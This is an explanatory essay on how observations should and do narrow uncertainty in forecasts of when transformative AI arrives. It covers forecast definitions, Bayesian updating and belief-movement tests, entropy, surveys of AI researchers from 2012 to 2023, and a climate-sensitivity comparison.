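# Which observations narrow uncertainty about when transformative AI arrives

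## What is being forecast and how its uncertainty is measured

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Researchers, professional forecasters and grant-makers have been trying to estimate when it will arrive for more than a decade, and they call such an estimate a timeline. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said her employer's funding decisions depended on whether the probability of arrival within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent. If it was, she said, more money should go to AI risk and to work tied to current institutions and methods. If arrival was 40 years away or more, slow projects such as working with high-school students would look better.

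Most published dates have since moved earlier. That shift alone does not give anyone grounds to be more certain of the date, because an observation can move a forecast by ten years and leave the forecaster as unsure as before.

### Reading a forecast

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over possible arrival years, including the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. Forecasters usually publish the median, which is the year by which arrival is as likely as not, and one percentile on either side of it. If those are the 10th and 90th percentiles, the years between them form an 80% range.

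The biological anchors forecast, which Ajeya Cotra circulated as a draft in 2020, estimates the cost of training a transformative AI by analogy with brains and evolution. Epoch AI, a research group that tabulated the best-known timelines, lists the forecast's probability of arrival as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 90% at some date after 2100. The probability by 2100 is 78%, and the remaining 22% covers later arrival or none at all. The probability rises by roughly two percentage points a year between 2031 and 2052, and by about 0.6 a year from then to 2100. Cotra called the particular estimates "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

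Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive typically have a long tail to the right, so any single number summarizes them poorly. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, is known for expecting advanced AI soon. The most likely year in his distribution was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

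Some forecasters fix the years instead and give a probability for each. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Converting these probabilities to percentiles requires fitting a curve, which may imply things the forecaster never said. Epoch AI fitted a curve to Karnofsky's 2060 and 2100 figures that implies a 10% probability by 2024, but warned that the fit would miss important parts of his view. Comparison tables sometimes include percentiles derived this way, so small differences between them mean little.

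### The targets

Forecasters do not all predict the same event. Cotra's test for transformative AI was economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She defined it by its effect on the world to avoid arguments about how the software would work internally. Her model dates a proxy, the year in which someone could afford the computation to train a single model capable of causing that growth. Transformation might come sooner if several specialised systems caused it together, or later if suitable training data were missing. Karnofsky's test was looser: AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". Ord's test is AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

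Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Kokotajlo's forecast above is for a more capable system, one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

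The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), uses two further targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour is reached when the same holds for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. An earlier survey, by Müller and Bostrom, defined HLMI more weakly, as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

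The narrowest target is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, defines it as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Forecasts of transformative AI use many different targets, so a change of definition can easily be mistaken for a change of belief. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent saw an even chance that AI could automate 90% of current human tasks within 25 years, and an even chance that it could automate 99% within 50 years. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Some of that gap is probably an effect of wording, since a world with HLMI would seem to have full automation of labour or be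 close to it.

The same thing happens within one person's forecasts over time. In Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the first reason she lists for an earlier date is a "somewhat lower bar" for transformative AI. She had pictured a system able to do nearly everything a remote worker does, including science. By 2022 she thought it enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, because that would speed up everything after it. This counts partly as a change of mind, since she was still forecasting the same effect but had a different view of which capability would bring it about. The AI Futures Project's change of milestone is a clearer case. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* concerned a "superhuman coder", defined by 30 times as many agents as the company has human research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times faster than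 its best engineer. The group later switched to the automated coder, which it regards as a somewhat weaker milestone. In August 2026 it also made explicit that its dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Comparing the group's medians over time requires correcting for both changes.

The choice of definition matters more as the forecast date gets closer. Cotra estimated in Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that for someone with a timeline of a few years, it "can easily double or triple your median forecast". She separates adequacy (AI can keep a field going, however badly, with no humans in it), parity (losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the people would) and supremacy (removing the people would speed it up). For AI research, she expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and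 supremacy within another year. A three-year gap between milestones made little difference when medians were 30 years away. Sarma and colleagues add that there are lags between a capability existing in a laboratory, companies deploying it, and the economy changing. Because of these lags, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

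### What "narrower" can mean

Suppose the target stays fixed. People still say "the forecasts have narrowed" of quite different developments.

Narrower uncertainty can mean a shorter range, with fewer years between the same two percentiles of a single forecast. It can also mean less disagreement, with different forecasters' medians closer together. Disagreement can shrink while individual ranges widen. Cotra told Filan that before her report people had tended to fall into two camps, one expecting AGI any day now and the other expecting it in about 70 years. She thought both camps should spread their forecasts more widely, and her model gave reasons for taking the decades in between seriously. Someone in either camp who accepted the argument would have become less certain and moved closer to the other camp. When Filan asked whether people should have been very uncertain before the report,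 Cotra said yes, and added, "I think they should be very uncertain after this report too."

Ord describes a similar case. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each gave a distribution for the year when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Their forecasts are now closer together, but that isn't evidence that either man's own range has narrowed.

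Survey results mix the two quantities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. For any average of this kind:

variance of the pooled forecast = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means

A pooled curve can tighten because individuals became surer or because they came to agree, and the curve alone doesn't show which. The published chart can also mislead. The band around the 2023 average is thinner than the band around the 2022 average only because the later survey had more respondents and so measured the average opinion more precisely. The paper states explicitly that the cause is "not respondents' predictions converging".

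A range can also shrink just because the date is nearer. Suppose a forecaster is always unsure by a factor of two either way. When the median is 20 years off, the range runs from 10 to 40 years, which is 30 years wide. When the median is four years off, the range runs from two to eight years, which is six years wide, a fifth of what it was. Dividing the width by the time remaining until the median shows that the relative uncertainty hasn't changed, since the result is 150% in both cases.

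Whether Cotra became more certain between 2020 and 2022 depends on how uncertainty is measured. Her 2020 forecast reached 10% probability by about 2032 and 60% by about 2064, a span of 32 years. Her 2022 forecast reached the same probabilities by about 2026 and 2050, a span of 24 years, and she described her timelines as more concentrated. They were more concentrated in years, but her median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040, so the span grew from 107% to 133% of the time remaining until the median. The 60% date was also nearly four times as far away as the 10% date in 2020, and seven times as far in 2022. By both of these relative measures, she had become less certain. Years are the right unit for deciding whether a five-year project will finish in time, but the share of time remaining is usually better for judging whether anyone has learned more about how AI develops.

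### Calibration

A narrow range reflects knowledge only if the forecaster is well calibrated. Otherwise it is just overconfidence. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if their 80% ranges contain the true answer about 80% of the time. Among well-calibrated forecasters, the one with narrower ranges knows more.

The test requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are none for transformative AI, which is a single event without an agreed date. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in contests, gave roughly a 10% chance that an AI would pass a very demanding version of the Turing test by 2024. None had by the end of that year, but this tells us next to nothing about the team's accuracy, since they had given that outcome a 90% chance. Even after transformative AI arrives, forecasts may be hard to score because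 the date of arrival may be unclear. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can be sure they were once below it and are now inside it without knowing which step took them in. Some commentators already hold that present systems qualify as AGI.

Forecasters can still check intermediate questions, such as whether a model will reach a given test score by a given year. The AI Futures Project did this with AI 2027 and found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Such checks can expose a bad model early. But Sarma and colleagues doubt how far good results on them apply to long-range forecasts, because a forecaster can be well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions and badly calibrated on a vague one decades out. A forecaster may also predict the pace of progress correctly and still be wrong about how much progress transformation requires.

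### A trend, a growth rate and a threshold

Most quantitative forecasts have that gap built into them. The forecaster picks a quantity that can be measured today, estimates how fast it is growing, and assumes a threshold at which the event happens. If growth is exponential, the arithmetic is short:

wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

The biological anchors forecast estimates when the growing amount of computation a developer can afford will reach the threshold needed to train a transformative model. Cotra's distribution for that threshold spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

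The AI Futures Project has a smaller model with the same structure. It tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20 for the automated coder. The tracked quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If only one estimate changes, the wait becomes 25 months with a threshold of 32, 15 months with a doubling time of three and a half months, or 44 months with a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound. Unusually, uncertainty about present uplift affects this model's forecast more than uncertainty about the threshold does.

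The formula also shows which errors shrink as the date approaches. If the doubling time is off by 20%, the wait is off by 20%, which amounts to fewer years when the wait is shorter. An error in the threshold doesn't shrink in this way. If the true threshold is 16 times higher than assumed, arrival comes four doubling times later, whether the forecaster expected it in thirty years or in three. Measuring the trend better doesn't reduce this error, so a forecast based on excellent data can still have a wide range because the threshold is unknown.

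Different kinds of evidence inform different parts of the formula. Records of computing power and scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation) inform the trend and its growth rate. Forecasters can also extrapolate scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. Data on how much AI speeds up AI research come closest to measuring the threshold itself, at least for the automated coder. Surveys, forecasting tournaments and publicly revised forecasts collect people's judgement about all the parts at once. For each kind of evidence, the question is whether it shortened anyone's range by more than the passing of time would have, brought forecasters closer together, or only moved the forecast date.

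## When evidence should narrow a forecast, according to probability theory

How far an observation should move a forecast depends on how much more probable it was under one hypothesis than under a rival one. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to turn old odds into new ones:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and is waiting to see whether any AI passes a difficult test by December. She puts the chance of a pass at 90% if transformative AI is that close and 30% if it isn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises her forecast to 75%. A failure has a ratio of 1/7, because its chance is 10% in the first case and 70% in the second, and lowers her forecast to 12.5%. If she instead thought an AI had an 80% chance of passing even with transformative AI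 further off, a pass would raise her forecast only to 53%, however impressive the result looked, because she would have mostly expected it either way.

In the first version, she can calculate in advance what her probability will be, on average, after December. She expects a pass with probability 60%, so the average is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5%, which is the 50% she started from. The two must match, because if the average were higher, she would already have grounds to raise her probability and should do so before December. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

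A rational forecaster's possible revisions cancel out when weighted by their probabilities, but they needn't be equally likely. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. Suppose he has an even chance of getting through the last 100 days without one. There is a 99.3% chance that the first day will be quiet, and a quiet day raises his chance of winning from 50% to 50.3%. A rational observer can be nearly sure that tomorrow's revision will be upward, because the likely small rise is balanced by the small chance of a gaffe that would take the probability to zero.

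A forecast of when something will arrive behaves in much the same way. In most years it doesn't arrive, and the expected date moves slightly later. A run of small revisions in one direction therefore doesn't prove that the forecast was mistaken. Neither does a change of direction, which has happened in some published AI timelines.

### Movement and the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's main result connects the size of a forecaster's revisions to how much she learns. For a yes/no event with probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at even odds and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, whatever the evidence and whatever the period,

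expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

If a revision takes the probability from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster knows 2p − 1 before the evidence comes in, and p − q averages zero because of the martingale property. The product therefore averages zero too, so the movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

Their example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and keeps track of the probability that both will be heads.

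| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, also 3/16, and none of it remains after the second toss. Any other way of learning the answer from the same starting probability would produce the same average movement. Movement equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average. No row of the table has a movement of 3/16, and after a first head the observer is more uncertain than at the start (4/16 against 3/16).

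This makes it possible to recognise excessive movement without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. Movement is never negative, so it can't exceed 20 times its average more than 5% of the time. For a forecaster who starts from even odds, that limit is 5, and Augenblick and Rabin prove a tighter one of about 2.07. Thirteen swings between 30% and 70% would exceed the tighter limit. There is no similar test for too little movement in a single case. If the politician gets to election day without a gaffe, a rational observer will have made 100 tiny revisions that add up to hardly any movement.

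For a forecast of a date, the mean takes the place of the probability and the variance takes the place of p(1 − p):

expected squared change in the mean = expected fall in variance

(This is the same decomposition that applies to a pooled survey, with the forecaster's possible future opinions in place of the respondents' present ones.)

If a forecast has a standard deviation of 15 years, its variance is 225. If the forecaster expects the coming year's evidence to shift the mean by five years, with earlier and later equally likely, the expected squared revision is 25, which lowers the expected variance to 200. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14.1 years, so even a revision as large as five years reduces the standard deviation by less than one year. To halve it in a single year, she would have to expect a revision of about 13 years, without knowing in which direction. A forecaster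 who is confident that her mean will barely change over the next year therefore can't expect her uncertainty to shrink much in that time.

The date version needs a finite variance, which a forecast lacks if it allows that transformative AI may never arrive. The yes/no version still works for such a forecast if the question is whether transformative AI will arrive by a fixed year.

### What real forecasters do

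People seem to revise their probability estimates too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the yes/no test to a study in which 3,408 volunteers made 593,218 probability estimates about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. Careless reporting probably doesn't explain the excess, since the errors would have needed a standard deviation of 13 percentage points at even odds. Individuals were also fairly consistent. Among people who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in one half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the other half. The volunteers earned nothing extra for accuracy, so the 20% figure may be too high for people with more at stake. In a large sports-betting market, the excess was under 5%.

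The problem may be worse for AI timelines. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a yes/no question. People reacted too little to the strong signals and too much to the weak ones, treating the very weakest as twice as strong as they were. Prices of options on the US stock market followed a similar pattern. Until a few weeks before an option expired, the beliefs implied by its price kept moving back and forth while uncertainty fell very little. In the last two weeks, they moved about as much as they should have, or less. Most AI news is a weak signal about an event that may be years away, and Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction under those conditions.

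The dates that forecasters publish aren't enough to run the test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of reported means can't by itself show that a forecaster is irrational, because for any such series, however erratic, there is some source of evidence that would make it likely. Small changes in the probability of remote dates can move the mean a lot. A 1% chance of arrival 1,500 years from now adds 15 years to the mean, so a forecaster who revises that chance from 1% to 2% and back again shifts her mean by about 15 years each time, while hardly changing her view of this century. To show that the mean has moved too much, a critic also needs to know her variance.

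Most published timelines give medians, which are even less suitable, because a rational forecaster can sometimes predict which way her median will move. Suppose she gives a 60% chance to arrival in 2030 and 40% to 2060, and will soon find out which is right. Her median is now 2030. Afterwards it will be either 2030 or 2060, so it can only stay the same or move later, and on average it will be 2042. A published probability of arrival by a fixed year has neither problem.

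### Entropy and mutual information

Variance suits someone who has to name a single date and whose loss is the square of the error. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show that every sound measure of uncertainty corresponds to some decision in this way, and that each has exactly one matching measure of how much information a piece of news conveys. The match for variance is the squared change in the mean. The match for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Within each pair, expected information equals the expected fall in uncertainty, but this equality fails if the two measures come from different pairs.

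The entropy of a forecast, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Eight equally likely years have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes/no answers are enough to pick out one of them. Entropy takes no account of how far apart the years are. An even split between 2030 and 2031 has an entropy of one bit, and so does an even split between 2030 and 2090. That makes it a poor guide for planning, but it can treat "never" as one more outcome, which variance can't.

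Mutual information is the expected fall in the entropy of the arrival date from an observation. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the observation is independent of the date. The University of Washington course notes *Average mutual information* add that an observation can't convey more information than its own entropy. For a yes/no question with even odds, that limit is one bit. Someone whose forecast is spread evenly over 32 years has 5 bits of entropy, so they need answers to at least five such questions to be sure of the year. If the answer to a question is already 90% likely to be yes, the limit falls to 0.47 bits. A question with a nearly certain answer can't be expected to narrow a forecast much, even if it is directly about AI. Researchers have used value-of-information scores to look for better questions.

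Individual observations can still widen a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts 90% probability on transformative AI arriving in the next four years, spread evenly, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the forty years after that. Then she learns of an obstacle that rules out the first four years, leaving forty equally likely years. The entropy of her forecast rises from 2.80 bits to 5.32, and the standard deviation rises from 7.6 years to 11.5.

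She hasn't made a mistake, and the evidence was very good. If it had ruled out the later years instead, the entropy would have fallen to 2 bits. The average over the two cases is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5.32, or 2.33 bits, so she could expect to narrow her forecast by 0.47 bits when she went looking for the obstacle, but she was unlucky. TU Berlin's *Joint Entropy and Conditional Entropy* lists the belief that every particular fact reduces entropy as a common mistake. In AI timelines, the same mistake would be to assume that a forecaster whose range has widened must have learned less than one whose range stayed the same.

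### A year in which nothing arrives

Each year that passes without transformative AI is evidence about when it will arrive, but usually weak evidence. If one forecaster gave it a 5% chance of arriving that year and another gave it 1%, the likelihood ratio between them is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After ten such years the ratio is 0.66, which is still not enough to decide between the two forecasts.

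The shape of a forecast determines how its range changes as time passes without transformative AI. The forecasts below start with nearly the same chance of arrival in the coming year. One gives a constant 5% chance each year until it arrives. Another spreads its probability evenly over the next 20 years. The heavy-tailed one gives a 20/(20 + t) chance that nothing has arrived after t years, which is still 10% after 180 years. All years are counted from the start of the forecast.

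| Forecast | 80% range at the start | 80% range after ten years without arrival | Chance of arrival in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance | 2 to 45 (43 years wide) | 12 to 55 (43 years wide) | 5%, then 5% |
| Even over 20 years | 2 to 18 (16 years wide) | 11 to 19 (8 years wide) | 5%, then 10% |
| Heavy-tailed | 2 to 180 (178 years wide) | 13 to 280 (267 years wide) | 4.8%, then 3.2% |

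If the forecaster assumes a constant 5% chance, ten years without arrival don't change her estimate of that chance, because she treated it as known. Her whole range moves ten years later and stays the same width. The evenly spread forecast narrows only because the forecaster was certain from the beginning that AI would arrive within 20 years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, that assumption was wrong.

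The heavy-tailed forecast widens because the forecaster doesn't know the yearly chance of success and lowers her estimate of it after each failure. This forecast follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(N + 2) after N failures. The figures in the table are for N = 19. Tom Davidson started from this rule in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on the probability of AGI by 2036, but he found severe problems with it. One awkward consequence of the rule is a 50% chance of success in the first year, before any failures.

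Davidson replaced it with a more general family of rules. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, these rules need a chance of success for the first year of AI research and a number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and one virtual success, the yearly chance is 1 in 370 after 70 years of failure and 1 in 380 after 80, so another decade without AGI would barely change the estimate.

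None of the forecasts in the table narrows relative to the time remaining until its median. For the evenly spread forecast, the 80% range is 160% of that time both before and after the ten years, and the percentages for the other two don't change either. The evenly spread forecast's range falls from 16 years to 8 only because time passes and the forecast has an assumed deadline.

A range can stay the same or widen for decades even though uncertainty has to fall on average, because the average includes the case in which AI arrives. Suppose AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. Counting in whole years, the expected wait is 20 years and its variance is 380. One year later, there is a 5% chance that AI has arrived and the variance is zero, and a 95% chance that the variance is still 380. The average is 361, a fall of 19. The mean arrival date moves 19 years earlier in the 5% case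 and one year later in the 95% case, so its expected squared change is 18.05 + 0.95 = 19, which equals the expected fall in variance. All of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which AI has arrived. Anyone who reviews AI timelines before then sees only the other case, so a record without any narrowing doesn't show that the forecasters reasoned badly.

### Climate sensitivity

Better evidence can narrow a range that has not changed for decades. An example from outside AI is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences review known as the Charney report estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range, with a probability of at least 66%.

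Scientists had learned a great deal about the climate in those 34 years. But according to *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024), estimates from the historical temperature record tended to be lower than those from ancient climates and computer models. The IPCC is only allowed to review research, not conduct its own, which limited its ability to combine these estimates statistically. Climate models had improved, but the latest generation disagreed about climate sensitivity even more than the one before.

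In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues instead asked how probable all the major sources of evidence together would be under each possible value of the sensitivity. Their 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, about half as wide as the IPCC's at the time. The IPCC adopted nearly the same range, 2.5 to 4°C, in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021). The chapter attributes the change to the combination of many sources and a better understanding of their strengths and weaknesses, rather than to any single breakthrough.

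Combining the sources helped because they excluded different values. Knowledge of physical processes alone gave a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.7°C. The warming since the nineteenth century made values below 1.8°C very unlikely but did little to constrain the upper end. High values implied more warming since the last ice age than the evidence from that period supports. Together, the sources gave a 90% range of 2 to 5°C.

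When two independent sources bear on the same values, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a climate sensitivity below 2°C starts with a 20% probability, and two such sources each have a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 against it. One source lowers the probability to about 6%, and both together lower it to 1.5%. If their errors have a common cause, the second source adds less, and Forster and colleagues note that the combined range will then be closer to the narrowest individual range.

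Several later studies have claimed still narrower ranges. Sherwood and Forest think these are overconfident, because each study chose one plausible set of assumptions and ignored the alternatives. In the 2020 analysis, switching between two priors that both had advocates moved an end of the range as much as leaving out an entire line of evidence. Sherwood and Forest also argue that more accurate measurements of past warming would make very little difference, because the measurement errors are already small and the hard part is inferring the sensitivity from the warming. Forecasters of transformative AI face a similar difficulty when they have a well-measured trend but don't know the threshold it must reach.

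When a range already combines several lines of evidence, a new one can narrow it only slightly. In *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) used satellite measurements of ice in clouds to correct climate models. Their 66% range for climate sensitivity went from 2.6–4.0°C to 2.5–3.7°C, so its width fell from 1.4 to 1.2 degrees. Even this small narrowing depends on a relationship they found across only eight models.

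AI forecasters have at least two disadvantages compared with climate scientists. Climate scientists can test an estimate against the many times the Earth has warmed and cooled, but there is no past case of transformative AI. AI forecasters' measurements are also probably less independent. Benchmark scores and time horizons come largely from the same few families of models doing tasks that are easy to grade, so a wrong assumption about how such results carry over to ordinary work would distort forecasts based on either measure.

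## Surveys of AI researchers, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, survey organisers have repeatedly asked AI researchers to estimate the year by which machines will have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of matching people at work. The answers show how the field's pooled forecast has changed, although few people answered in more than one round.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take a survey, and 170 replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They used the weaker definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which only requires matching a typical person in most professions. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. For the 90% date, 28 people ticked "never".

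These dates depended on who replied. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI and might be predisposed to expect it early. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. The median date was 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied but got only three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents thought differently.

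Later surveys also show that an organiser can get an early date, and sometimes a narrow range, by choosing whom to ask. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that closed in January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* characterises the respondents as junior AI professionals and reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040.

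### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reduced this problem by inviting authors who had recently published at leading conferences. For its first survey, in 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and expanded it in 2023 to authors from six publication venues, 2,778 of whom (15%) replied.

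All three rounds used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task, and also asked about full automation of labour. The table gives the dates from the averaged curves, as recalculated by Grace and colleagues for the 2023 survey. The last column divides the gap between the two dates by the time from the survey to the 50% date.

| Milestone and survey | 10% chance | 50% chance | Gap | Gap relative to time remaining |
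|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 36 years | 80% |
| HLMI, 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years | 82% |
| HLMI, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 20 years | 83% |
| Full automation, 2016 | 2036 | 2138 | 102 years | 84% |
| Full automation, 2022 | 2050 | 2164 | 114 years | 80% |
| Full automation, 2023 | 2037 | 2116 | 79 years | 85% |

When the HLMI median moved from 2060 to 2047, the gap between the 10% and 50% dates shrank from 31 years to 20. The time remaining until the median shrank by almost the same proportion, from 38 years to 24, so the gap didn't narrow relative to the time remaining.

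The percentages in the last column are also close to 85%, the figure that would result if HLMI had the same chance of arriving every year, whatever that chance was. The pooled forecast was roughly equivalent to a constant chance of just under 2% a year in 2022 and just under 3% in 2023. Respondents therefore expected HLMI sooner in 2023, but their pooled forecast was no more specific about the date.

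The small changes between 2016 and 2022 need little explanation. A smooth curve through the two 2016 dates, updated only for HLMI not having arrived by 2022, gives a 10% chance by about 2030 and a 50% chance by about 2065. The 2022 respondents gave slightly earlier dates, 2029 and 2060.

The 13-year shift in the next 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, was a real change of opinion. Surveying more venues probably didn't cause it, because 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest. However, the predicted dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the shift was in the most distant and least precisely defined milestones.

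There is little sign that researchers came to agree. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. The smaller gap might reflect convergence, but the comparison groups are different and all the dates had moved closer to the present. Many respondents may not know how much they disagree. When asked how far their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much".

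Müller and Bostrom's 10% and 50% dates were only 18 years apart, a smaller gap than in the later forecasts. They took the median answer for each probability separately, which leaves out most of the disagreement between respondents, whereas averaging everyone's curves includes it. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, pooled the same answers by both kinds of method and got a visibly steeper curve from the medians, so a change of method could easily be mistaken for a narrowing of opinion.

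AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025, its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon", and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

### Two wordings of nearly the same question

The median forecast for full automation of labour was 77 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023, even though HLMI would seem to imply full automation of labour or something close to it. At least in the first survey, most participants got the HLMI question and a smaller group got the one about occupations, so few had a chance to notice the conflict.

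Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have given the date when employers would actually replace people, although the question told them not to.

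The form of the HLMI question also affects the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave its probability by three fixed years. In 2023, the first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The two forms are logically equivalent, and nobody knows which is more accurate, so the researchers gave them equal weight. The 17-year gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift the 2023 survey is known for.

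The range from any one question is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about wording. Suppose someone treats HLMI and full automation as the same event and gives both wordings equal weight. Averaging smooth curves through the 2023 dates then gives a 10% chance by about 2029 and a 50% chance by about 2066. Those dates are 37 years apart, nearly twice the gap for HLMI alone.

The surveys are good evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but poor evidence of when it will arrive. Between 2022 and 2023, the median wait for HLMI fell by 37%, and the wait for full automation fell by 35% as the estimate moved from 2164 to 2116. The proportional changes were almost the same even though the two questions had very different answers. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates for HLMI, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

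### Is AI always 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that the predicted date for AI always stays the same distance in the future. They used 95 predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single date. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which they called weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range. They reported a similar pattern in non-experts' predictions and in 15 predictions that had already failed.

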